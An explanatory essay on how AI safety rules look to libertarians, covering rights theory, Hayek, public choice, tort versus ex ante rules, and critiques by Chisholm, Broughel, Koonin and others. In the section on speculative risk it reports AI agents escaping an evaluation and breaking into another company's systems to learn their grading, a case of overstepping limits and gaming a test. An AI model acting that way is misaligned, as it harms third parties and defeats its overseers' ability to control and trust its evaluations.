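# Making the Case for AI Safety Rules to Libertarians and Free-Market Audiences

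## Libertarian principles and the kinds of AI safety rule

AI safety rules are laws that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The US debate about them mostly concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few companies that build it. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the legal primer *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills' subjects range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems.

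Libertarians tend to oppose new regulation of any industry, and most oppose new regulation of AI. Some nevertheless accept that a frontier model could help cause a disaster, and they have to decide which rules, if any, they can tolerate. Their decision depends largely on why they distrust regulation, and their reasons differ.

### Three strands of libertarian thought

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry describes libertarianism as a family of political views that treat individual freedom as the highest political value and coercion as its opposite. In the best-known version, the state may run only police, courts and an army. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry places this view between anarcho-capitalism and classical liberalism. Anarcho-capitalists would abolish even this minimal state and buy protection on the market, while classical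 liberals trust markets but would also let the state provide some public goods.

Rights-based libertarians reason from the non-aggression principle, which holds that it is wrong to start using force against people or their property, and that force is justified only in response. The novelist Ayn Rand wrote that "no man may initiate the use of physical force against others", and the economist Murray Rothbard used similar wording. Long, in *Nonaggression Axiom*, explains that the principle binds officials as much as private citizens, so officials who enforce a law that demands anything more than refraining from aggression commit aggression themselves. Good results do not excuse them, so in Long's example the principle forbids drafting citizens to deter an invasion, even if the draft would prevent far more violence than it involves. A company that has hurt nobody therefore has a strong claim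 to be left alone. But most versions of the principle count threats as aggression, so the strength of that claim depends largely on whether releasing a dangerous product resembles a threat.

Classical liberals worry more about what governments can know and what officials want. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without ever learning what happened. Hayek argued that no central board could have ordered these cuts, because the relevant facts (who has spare stock, which machine stands idle, what a customer would accept instead) never exist in one place. A regulator who writes one rule for every business that uses AI faces the same difficulty.

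Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. That concession seems to cover whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, but not whether a small clinic should use AI to schedule its nurses. So Hayek's argument is probably stronger against rules on the everyday use of AI than against a narrow test for dangerous abilities. It also depends on the person on the spot knowing the local facts. AI developers fit that description imperfectly, because their models may have abilities they don't know about, as *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out.

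The argument about incentives comes from public choice, the branch of economics that studies voters, politicians and officials as people pursuing their own interests. James Buchanan, one of its founders, called it "politics without romance". In the Econlib encyclopedia, William Shughart explains it by comparing a house purchase with a flood-control project. A house buyer gets the benefits and pays for them, and no sale happens unless both sides gain. Owners on a floodplain can vote for a project that their neighbours on the hill must help pay for. Small groups with a lot at stake also organise more easily than large groups with little at stake, which is how farmers win subsidies from millions of shoppers. For an AI agency, the worry is regulatory capture, in which the industry comes to steer its own regulator. Public choice is still compatible with some rules. A 2026 Econlib essay argues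 that politics can also be a form of cooperation, in which people agree on rules that allow exchanges the market alone cannot achieve.

Technology libertarians want the freedom to build without asking permission first. Their standard text is *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), in which the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that, by default, inventors should not need official approval before they develop and release something new. He reasons that people learn by trial and error, so a society that forbids a trial loses what people would have learned from it as well as the product. Anyone who wants a restriction in advance must therefore carry the burden of proof. Frazier (2026), in a brief for the James Madison Institute, likewise describes American history from the steamboat to the railroad as "try first and regulate later".

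Thierer allows exceptions. He does not object to government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and he thinks precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, though even then he would want a cost-benefit analysis. This leaves a narrow opening for some AI rules. Winter and Bullock, who do not share Thierer's position, argue that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, so anyone who favors a hands-off policy for AI is implicitly assuming that AI will never become comparably dangerous. They and Thierer disagree less about liberty than about what AI will be able to do.

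Different strands of libertarian thought can object to the same rule for different reasons. Suppose a law made every developer pass a government safety test before releasing a model. A follower of Rothbard would ask what the developer has done to anyone. A reader of Hayek would doubt that the testers could know where to set the pass mark, and a public choice economist would suspect that the largest companies would help set it. Thierer would ask for strong evidence of harm. Answering one of these objections does little to answer the others, and many libertarians hold two or three of them.

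Like libertarians, many conservatives and populists distrust regulators, but they would still use state power for ends they favour. One opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, argues that AI companies should face the antitrust, consumer-protection and child-safety rules that govern other markets. Libertarians object to the power itself, whoever holds it. Accordingly, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance’s *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praised the White House for treating innovation as permissionless and urged Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, to abandon her AI bill.

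### The institutions

Five organisations do much of the public arguing for these views. The Cato Institute (2026), founded in 1977, is a policy research organisation devoted to individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. In February 2026 it appointed Kevin Frazier, who wrote the brief on trying first, to work on AI. The libertarian magazine Reason dates from 1968, and its publisher, the Reason Foundation, is a nonprofit with no party affiliation. Leonard Read founded the Foundation for Economic Education, the oldest of the five, in 1946. It teaches free-market economics, largely to students. The Mercatus Center, an academic research centre at George Mason University, studies how markets solve problems and published Thierer's book. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, founded in 1984, works most directly on regulation, which it wants to reform in fields from energy to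 food and drugs.

### The legal and economic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the harm a driver's exhaust does to people living beside the road. Economists who favour markets have long accepted that externalities are a problem, because a driver who does not pay for the dirty air has too little reason to reduce it.

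An ex ante rule is a legal requirement that applies before any harm occurs. For example, a person must pass a driving test before driving alone, even if that person would never have hit anybody. Tort liability, the duty to pay for harm done to others, applies after harm occurs, and victims enforce it by suing.

Tort liability has two main standards. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, so a driver who was reading a text message pays for the crash, while a careful driver whose tyre burst without warning probably does not. Under strict liability, the defendant pays either way. American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. If the explosion cracks a neighbour's wall, the demolition company must pay for the damage even if its crew was careful.

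Curl and Rozenshtein treat liability as partly preventive, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. They see a trade-off between acting before harm occurs and acting after it. Ex ante rules suit harms that nobody can undo, or that arrive too fast for a court to help, but lawmakers have to guess the harms in advance and may forbid too much. The two approaches also burden different people. Developers bear the cost of complying with an ex ante rule and usually pass it on to their customers, whereas under liability the victim suffers the loss first and then has to find a lawyer.

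### The possible rules, in order of restriction

Proposals for frontier AI run from adding nothing to halting the work. The table gives the main types, starting with the least restrictive.

| Kind of rule | What a company training a frontier model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Existing general law | Obey the same contract, fraud and injury law as any other business |
| New liability | Pay for harm from its model under a standard written for AI, and perhaps carry insurance |
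| Disclosure | Publish its safety policies and report serious incidents |
| Outside audit | Let independent specialists test the model or inspect its safety practices |
| Licensing (pre-approval) | Get official permission before training or releasing the model |
| Pause | Stop training more capable models until the authorities lift the ban |

Existing law applies to AI companies. Curl and Rozenshtein report that parents have sued the chatbot company Character.AI and OpenAI over their children's suicides. California's AB 316 bars the defense that an AI agent acted on its own. Free-market lawyers like this approach. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) praised the White House's AI framework for addressing harms instead of speculative risks and for relying on existing legal institutions where possible. New liability rules would change the standard for holding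 companies liable. One version would add compulsory insurance or an industry compensation fund, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents.

State legislatures have gone furthest on catastrophic risk with disclosure rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their policies for handling such risk. If a developer breaks its own published framework or fails to report a safety incident, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write these laws and Illinois's SB 315 into a federal statute and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

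Most of the frontier companies have made voluntary commitments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, to have their models tested before launch, as another opinion piece in the Washington Examiner notes. An audit rule would make similar testing compulsory. Licensing goes further because an official could refuse a license. Winter and Bullock compare strict licensing to the approval of new drugs, with companies allowed to develop only systems they have already shown to be safe. They oppose strict licensing and see no realistic near-term chance of a treaty banning frontier development.

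The order follows how much a company must do, or give up, before anyone gets hurt, and not every libertarian would accept it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who calls himself a classical liberal, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he "especially" despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing software design. Someone who shares that view might well prefer a short disclosure law to open-ended lawsuits. A rights-based libertarian is more likely to rank liability as the milder rule, since payment for damage is restitution, while a disclosure law compels speech from a company that may have harmed nobody. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that American courts could raise a similar objection under the First Amendment.

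### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large loss of life or property from AI, whether people misuse a system or lose control of it. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future. An attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

Ball takes the first seriously and doubts the second. He has in mind cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, probably followed by biological weapons, and he supports a role for the state in managing such risks. He opposes pauses and bans. His definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the usual one because it covers only human misuse, not cases in which the AI itself turns on people. An AI system that escapes its operators' control and does enormous damage without threatening the species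 therefore falls between the two categories. Readers who say they take "catastrophic risk" seriously may or may not mean to include that case.

Thierer's five conditions for precaution help to explain why this audience splits where it does. Extinction is as irreversible and catastrophic as a harm can be, but a sceptic will call it improbable and far off, so it fails two of the conditions. A cyberattack on a power grid is tangible and could come soon, so it is much easier to persuade technology libertarians to accept precautions against it, even if they think talk of extinction is science fiction.

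People who doubt that AI threatens extinction can also support a rule. Curl and Rozenshtein record that the computer scientist Andrew Ng told a Senate forum in 2023 that the extinction warnings were "sensationalist", and in the same statement urged Congress to mandate transparency. Existential risk matters most to the case for stricter measures. Some scholars argue that if a loss is effectively infinite, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any ordinary benefit, which would justify very heavy restrictions. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits may be just as large, since a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states anyway.

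## The case for adding no new AI rules

The mildest option is to leave the law as it is. Most people who defend this option accept that AI will do some harm, but they think courts and agencies can already deal with most of it. They also think a legislature writing special rules for AI today would probably target the wrong things.

### Chisholm's five arguments

In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published by the Foundation for Economic Education in October 2026, Chisholm argues that printing, photography, cars and planes each set off a panic that rose, peaked and faded as people grew used to the technology and dealt with its real risks. He thinks the panic over AI is still rising. Because many feared harms never arrive and the real ones often surprise nearly everyone, he expects rules written in advance to target the wrong harms. His list of technologies is selective,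 though. Asbestos and leaded petrol also became part of daily life, and the alarm about them came decades late.

He also argues that people notice risks more readily than benefits. The news covers deepfakes but not tumours that an algorithm catches early. He is probably right about harms that have already happened, but less clearly right about disasters without precedent. These also give journalists nothing to report, and people may well worry about them too little.

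Regulators have a similar bias, because the public blames them for visible harm and not for delay. Congress holds hearings when officials approve a drug that kills someone, but the patients a delayed drug would have saved never find out. *Rules for Robots*, Broughel's 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulatory setbacks kept it off the market for as long as ten years.

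Chisholm's own example is drones. The Federal Aviation Administration requires operators to keep a drone within sight unless they get a waiver. It proposed easing the limit in 2025, but the new rule had still not taken effect when he wrote. He argues that drones could be carrying medicine and inspecting pipelines over much longer distances, and that Amazon can afford to seek approval more easily than a start-up can. The example shows how a permission requirement can hold back useful technology when the regulator is slow. It is little evidence against a disclosure law or a liability rule, since the drones would have flown under either. A drone's worst accident is also fairly small, which makes years of delay hard to justify.

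The fourth argument is that rules can have harmful side effects. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seat belts and other required equipment led people to drive more aggressively, which cancelled much of the safety gain. Chisholm adds that overregulating nuclear power keeps dirtier fuels in use. These are good reasons to estimate a rule's side effects before passing it, but weaker reasons to pass nothing, because a rule that loses much of its benefit may still be worth having.

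Chisholm's last argument, which he calls the most important, is that general law already covers AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and negligence law applies both to companies that build models and to companies that use them. Courts are weighing claims that AI products had defective designs or lacked proper warnings. Civil-rights law governs algorithmic hiring, and antitrust law forbids price-fixing, including by algorithm.

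Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline negligent. The tribunal didn't need a new chatbot law, and every other company with a chatbot could learn from the ruling. Chisholm thinks thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than one agency considering hypothetical ones, which is roughly Hayek's argument about local knowledge applied to courts. He fears that a broad AI statute drafted during a panic would lock early mistakes into law.

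The case was easy for the law to handle because the passenger knew that he had lost money and who was to blame, the sum was part of one airfare, and the airline could pay it. How well the example applies to frontier AI depends on how many of these conditions also hold there.

Another objection comes from within the free-market camp. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects existing law and private adjustment to settle most everyday AI problems, but he complains that existing law is often "confusing, overbroad, overeager, wrong-headed, or simply outdated". Leaving the law alone therefore has drawbacks that Chisholm does not account for.

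### What officials can know, and what they should have to prove

On a Cato Institute podcast in summer 2026, the economist John Cochrane criticized a statement in which hundreds of economists, researchers and technology figures urged policymakers to act now and steer AI. He found this absurd because the same people admitted that they did not understand what AI would do. Early planes were dangerous too, he said, but no regulator told Orville Wright where to put the flaps, and people found the problems and fixed them. He argued that anyone who wants a rule should first document a market failure, then show that the rule would correct it, and then consider how the regulator might also fail.

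Cochrane has held this view for some time. In a 2024 essay, which Stanford HAI quotes in a summary, he wrote that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". In the essay's conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he disagrees with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had warned that disrupting complex social relations can have "all kinds of unforeseen consequences". Both men assume that nobody can foresee the effects, but Acemoglu infers that society should pay more attention beforehand, while Cochrane infers that it should wait. Because they share that assumption, the choice between them depends on which mistake would be easier to correct afterwards.

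Cochrane's advice to "wait and see" was also mostly about jobs. If AI displaces office workers over several years, Congress will see it in the unemployment figures and can respond. He applied the same advice much more boldly to unknown dangers, which he said worried him more than cyberattacks, citing the example of early aviation.

Broughel argues that lawmakers should first show that a problem exists and is severe or widespread, using more than a few anecdotes as evidence. They should then define success in measurable terms and list the alternatives, including no action, private standards and existing law. Finally, they should rank these options by costs and benefits, or by comparing the risks a rule removes with the risks it creates. For driverless cars, he lists nine options and notes that a lazy analysis would examine only one, mandatory testing before launch.

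He warns that arguments about extinction can wreck this procedure through what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the original story, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You hardly believe him, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rule would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the rule saves eight lives on average, worth $80 million at $10 million a life. If we also count 10 million billion people who might live in the future, it saves 10 million lives on average, worth $100 trillion, which is close to a year's world output. The estimate rises only because we counted more people, with no new evidence about AI.

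Broughel's remedy is to demand evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed rule would reduce it. This works well against stories about one-in-a-billion risks, but it doesn't work against a risk that is merely unlikely, such as a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle. Broughel accepts this, and thinks the strictest oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also concedes that waiting may not work for existential risks, although he presumes there would be early signs.

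Broughel's preference for letting society adapt is less well supported. He compares prevention (rules imposed from above) with resilience (markets that make society richer and better able to cope) across eight scenarios for AI that matches human abilities in most areas. He makes resilience the default because it wins outright in four scenarios and prevention wins in none. But in two of those four, such AI is impossible or benign, and in the other two, no policy can prevent the harm. Wherever the danger is real and a policy could work, neither approach wins outright.

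### Koonin on the limits of regulating development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development, which people tend to lump together. Governments can regulate how hospitals, lenders and police use AI, and many already do. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that governments can restrain the development of more capable models worldwide.

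He gives three reasons. First, inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Second, countries abandon agreements that require large sacrifices, as they have with climate targets, and AI brings military power as well as money. Third, the people who would lose from restraint include cancer doctors, farmers and teachers, so he doubts that any government could sustain restraint for long.

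This is a strong argument against a treaty meant to stop dangerous AI from existing anywhere. It is much weaker against rules for how an American company runs its laboratory, because the government knows where that company is and can sue it. Koonin agrees, and his paper, one of the better ones against regulating AI development, ends by proposing a new mandatory rule for developers. He rejects approval before release, but would require frontier companies to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to make them available in confidence to a designated government body.

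### Is catastrophic risk speculative?

Much of this case rests on a factual belief that nobody has shown AI to be catastrophically dangerous. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued this early in 2026 in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Reason. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI research will produce machines smarter than people and that these machines will kill everyone. They want governments to stop the research, by air strikes on data centres if necessary.

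Chilson objected mainly to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which makes any very intelligent system, by definition, one that shapes the world. But a system can predict without being able to steer. Google Maps, for example, predicts a commute but cannot drive the car. Chilson wrote that language models only predict. Companies were building "agents" on top of them, but he said that engineers designed the goal-setting and planning parts using older methods that people can understand. He added that even a superintelligent machine would face markets and societies that react to it in ways it could not forecast. He concluded that the book's case rested on "thought experiments and extrapolations, not evidence".

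The point about the definition still stands, but the description of the technology as mere prediction does not. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. A system that breaks into another company's computers to get information is doing more than predicting. The breach comes nowhere near proving that AI will kill everyone, which remains an extrapolation, but the narrower claim that AI agents can do serious damage nobody asked for is no longer "speculative". Chilson himself listed cybersecurity and misuse among the real risks that deserve "thoughtful governance".

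Ball thinks calling the risk speculative is also bad politics. He writes that most libertarians who fear state control of AI have resorted to ever more elaborate arguments that catastrophic risks don't exist, and that this "at best, buys you a little time". Once a model can be used as a weapon, the national-security agencies will want to control it, and if libertarians have no narrow proposal ready, other people will write the law.

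Events since then fit Ball's prediction fairly well. Within weeks of the breach, Congress had a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down a model during a loss of control, as The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reported in August. But the proposal came even though California already had a disclosure law for frontier developers. Ball may therefore be right that denial fails but wrong that a modest rule would hold the state back.

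### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change minds?

Opponents of new AI rules mostly did not respond to the breach. Chisholm wrote in October, well after it happened, but never mentions it. Broughel, Koonin and Chilson published before the breach, so their papers could not have been responses to it. As late as June, Chilson and Thierer were objecting to an "escalation of government intervention" against the AI company Anthropic, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

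Writers at the libertarian magazine Reason also held their position, though their tone changed somewhat. *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026) told the pro-AI side to stop treating its opponents as conspirators, while still rejecting their conclusion. Two weeks later, *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026) predicted that measures to slow AI would produce little of use beyond lawsuits against AI companies. *Don’t blame AI labs for what hackers do with their tools* (2026) opposed a federal "power grab" after a major attack. That headline fits a criminal who misuses a chatbot, but it fits the July incident poorly because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

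Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is perhaps the best witness for existing law, because his company was the victim of an AI cyberattack. He said in September that current cyber laws were probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). But in August he had called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, The New York Sun reported.

A private group and government bodies responded under existing law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and that a Georgetown law professor told senators current statutes might offer some remedies. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the Federal Trade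 Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries by early November.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, nevertheless see a gap. The summer's incidents happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. Much of Chisholm's list (warranties, terms of service, deceptive advertising, defective products) depends on there being a customer, and these incidents involved none. Negligence and computer-access law do not require a customer, so the gap is partial.

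### When waiting for real cases works

Chisholm, Cochrane and Thierer all infer that the law should wait for real cases because people learn from them. This is sound when early mistakes are small and somebody can reverse them, or at least stop them from spreading. The Air Canada case easily met that condition, and aviation met it too. A crash killed the people aboard and perhaps a few on the ground, investigators studied the wreckage, and airlines could ground similar planes.

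Some AI mistakes would not be reversible. A developer that publishes a model's files cannot recall the copies, so if the model turns out to help people make pathogens, the first incident may also be the worst. Damages paid to the survivors of a pandemic would not undo the harm.

Defenders of waiting can fairly reply that bad rules are hard to reverse too. Cochrane says that vague fears shut off nuclear power for a generation. Frazier (2026) offers a partial answer in *The AI Future*. He thinks talk of doom has drawn legislators towards unusual cases, but he would still accept new rules if they had expiry dates and compulsory reviews. A reporting duty that proves useless is a small mistake if it lapses after five years, but a licensing agency would be much harder to get rid of.

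They could also say that the July breach went the way they expected, since the error came early, did limited damage, and led to lawsuits and hearings. That reading is reasonable and makes the breach one of the early signs Broughel was counting on. But the argument for waiting then requires somebody to act on the sign, and a person who asked for evidence in 2023 should be able to say what evidence would be enough.

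Chisholm's thousands of courts also can't learn from disputes that never reach them. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI experiments went wrong. Judges will see very few of these incidents.

### Rules that could pass Chisholm's test

Chisholm does leave room for a rule that applies before anyone gets hurt. He asks lawmakers to say exactly what the danger is, explain "why current law falls short" and design a remedy no broader than the problem.

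AI help with biological weapons probably passes the test for a new rule, because the danger is specific and current law falls short. Punishment and damages come only after a germ has been released, and nobody can undo the release. Koonin suggests a narrow remedy: requiring companies that manufacture DNA to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. That would put the burden on a few laboratories rather than on AI developers. He also warns that AI can help design new sequences that the list would miss, so screening may not be enough for long. If it isn't, Broughel's restriction on access to the software itself would be easier to defend.

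The case for Delangue's reporting rule is also decent. Computer-access law may punish a company whose agents attack somebody, but it does not require the company to disclose publicly how the attack happened. The rule would cost little and would supply the real cases that Chisholm wants courts to learn from. Its supporters would still have to show what California's existing duty to report safety incidents does not cover.

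A comprehensive AI statute would fail the test because it specifies no particular danger. So would a general pause, at least until its supporters can say which danger it would prevent and why nothing narrower would do. "Loss of control" is a harder case. Before July the term was mostly abstract, but legislators can now cite an incident in which a company's agents left a test and broke into another firm's computers. Whether current law falls short in that case depends partly on pending lawsuits.

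## Whether putting others at risk violates their rights

A rights-based libertarian will want to know whether the developer has wronged anybody before asking whether current law falls short. If training a dangerous model is aggression, a rule against it is organised self-defence, but otherwise the people enforcing the rule are the aggressors. Usually the developer has not yet hurt anybody but has exposed other people to a chance of harm, and libertarians have never agreed on whether imposing such a risk is aggression.

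### Mill and the non-aggression principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a person against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Many classical liberals still start from this rule, known as the harm principle. Mill applied it to some risks, writing that "a definite risk of damage" to other people takes an act out of the sphere of liberty. But he did not say how large the risk must be, and he warned that a probability of damage does not always justify interfering.

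John Stuart Mill thought the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because poison also has innocent uses, he would have let shops sell it with a warning label and a register of buyers. An AI model that can help design both vaccines and pathogens raises much the same difficulty.

The non-aggression principle clearly prohibits punching someone, but it is less clear on whether it prohibits actions that only risk harming someone. For example, a motorist who might have a heart attack at the wheel endangers other people without threatening them.

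### Rothbard's test

Murray Rothbard argued in *The Ethics of Liberty* (the chapter also appears in Mises Daily as *The Right to Self-Defense*) that people may use force against a threat only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct", meaning that someone has begun an overt act. A robber who pulls a gun and demands a wallet meets this test, but a man with an angry look across the street does not. In unclear cases, Rothbard put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force.

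Rothbard rejected "risk" as a justification for using force because he thought it could excuse almost anything. Supporters of Prohibition had argued that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes. By the same reasoning, he said, the state could force everyone to take vitamins, since a deficiency makes people irritable and irritable people may turn to crime.

This is a good argument about alcohol, partly because the drinker must still decide to commit a crime before there is a victim. Rothbard held that a man who urges a mob to burn and loot is not responsible for what it does, because every rioter chose freely. A follower of his would probably blame a terrorist who misuses a model, not the company that built it. But when an AI agent does damage that nobody asked for, no criminal's choice comes between the company's work and the harm. Rothbard's reasoning therefore protects developers better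 against complaints about misuse than about loss of control, although many free-market readers find misuse the more believable danger.

Rothbard (1982) applied the test to pollution in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, published in the Cato Journal. He argued that smoke a neighbour can see or smell invades their property, and that the polluter must pay even if they were careful, unless they were polluting there first. Radio waves also cross everyone's land, but he argued that nobody may forbid them because nobody can sense them and they do no known harm. If they turned out to cause cancer, he thought a court should stop them, but only after a victim had proved beyond reasonable doubt that a particular transmitter caused a particular illness. Statistics would not be enough. When another writer complained that victims of air pollution could almost never prove which factory had harmed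 them, Rothbard answered that "we must assent uncomplainingly".

In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard accused nineteenth-century courts of deliberately letting factory smoke violate property rights. In his 1982 article, he still held that the right against pollution was absolute, but he set the standard of proof so high that many polluters could keep polluting. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Bet On It Book Club*, thinks Rothbard in practice gave up his earlier hard line in this article.

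Rothbard also defended his refusal to weigh risks at all by arguing that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If you must wait for an overt act, you run a greater risk of attack, but a smaller risk that a frightened neighbour will shoot you by mistake. He added that risk is subjective, so no one can add up the risks to different people. The first point is fair when two people are watching each other across a street, but weaker when one side risks its life and the other risks only a delayed product. The second is hard to reconcile with insurance, which Rothbard recommended in the same passage, because insurers compare and add up the risks to different people.

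The obvious objection is that waiting for an overt act may leave it too late to prevent the harm. *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War* (Gordon, 2014) reports that the legal scholar Richard Epstein, a classical liberal, made this objection about foreign enemies, warning that if the United States acts only on a direct threat, "it may be too late".

### Nozick's attempt to draw a line

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed risk in chapter 4 of his defence of the minimal state, partly in answer to Rothbard. A long conversation with Rothbard had first interested Nozick in anarchism, according to *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026).

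Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered a simple formula. An act violates a person's rights if its expected harm to that person reaches some fixed value:

probability of harm × size of harm ≥ threshold

Nozick admitted that neither he nor anyone else had a satisfactory theory of how much expected harm a risk must carry before it violates someone's rights. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold cannot be higher than a penny. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of one penny. A year of driving past the same houses would probably put the residents at more risk than that.

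He then considered how a society could handle risky acts without such a theory. It could ban them all, but this would forbid ordinary activities such as running trains and mines. These endanger passers-by as much as forcing them to play Russian roulette with a revolver that has enough chambers. A ban would also restrict people who would never have hurt anyone, such as an epileptic who could have driven safely for a lifetime.

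Society could instead allow every risky act, provided that the person responsible compensates anyone hurt. Nozick objected that people would live in fear. Suppose you hear that a man collected $2,000 for a broken arm, and you think he did rather well. Then a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid. Under this system, people who were afraid but never hurt get nothing, and Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in banning such acts. Keeping the acts secret would not help, because people who know that they are allowed and go unreported will worry anyway. He also noted that money may not be able to compensate for some injuries, and that the person responsible may be unable to pay.

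A third option is to pay everyone who is put at risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Nozick thought this was the fairest approach but enormously cumbersome.

His own proposal was to let society prohibit some risky acts if the people made safer compensate those whom the ban seriously disadvantages. If we forbid people with epilepsy to drive, we owe them something like the cost of taxis, because almost everyone drives and life is hard without driving. But if neighbours stop a factory owner from using a very dangerous process that would be harmless if all went well, he thought they should "surely not" have to pay for the lost profit. Few people use such a process, and an owner who loses the most profitable option usually has others.

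A frontier developer looks much more like the factory owner than the epileptic. If the state forbids it to train one model, it can still sell its existing ones. But the answer depends on how we describe the act, a weakness Nozick recognized. Using the factory owner's dangerous process is also a way of earning a living, and a developer could say it is only writing software, as millions of people do.

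Followers of Rothbard need not accept any of this. Warren, whose sympathies are closer to Rothbard's, argues that Nozick's defence of the state fails at every step, and that a central problem is Nozick's unstated assumption that rights are less than absolute. The real disagreement is probably over whether rights are absolute, because it is hard to see how anyone who thinks they are could trade risks against benefits.

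### Trivial violations

The economist David Friedman argues in *The Machinery of Freedom* that absolute rights would forbid everyday acts. If I fire a thousand-megawatt laser at your front door, I violate your property rights. If I turn it down to the brightness of a flashlight, I am still sending light onto your land without permission. Taken literally, the principle would stop me from striking a match where you can see it, or from breathing out, since I exhale carbon dioxide.

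Friedman makes the same argument about probability. You may knock a revolver out of my hand if I point it at your head with one bullet in six chambers, but it is less clear whether you may if it has a thousand chambers, or a million. A pilot always has some small chance of going off course and crashing, so a strict reading of rights would require permission from everyone within the plane's range. If only significant risks count, somebody has to decide which risks are significant, and Friedman thinks this takes us back to judging rules by their consequences.

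In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2013) drew a dilemma from Friedman's revolver example. Either the principle permits every risk, because a risk isn't aggression until somebody gets hurt, or it permits none, and neither rule is sensible. Most people judge a risk by its size, the value of the activity and the cost of safer alternatives, but Zwolinski says these considerations carry no weight under an absolute ban on aggression. He had argued in an earlier essay, *Libertarianism and Pollution*, that blowing smoke at someone differs from clubbing them only in degree. *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (Zwolinski 2016) calls the absolute version of the principle "grossly implausible" but defends a more moderate one.

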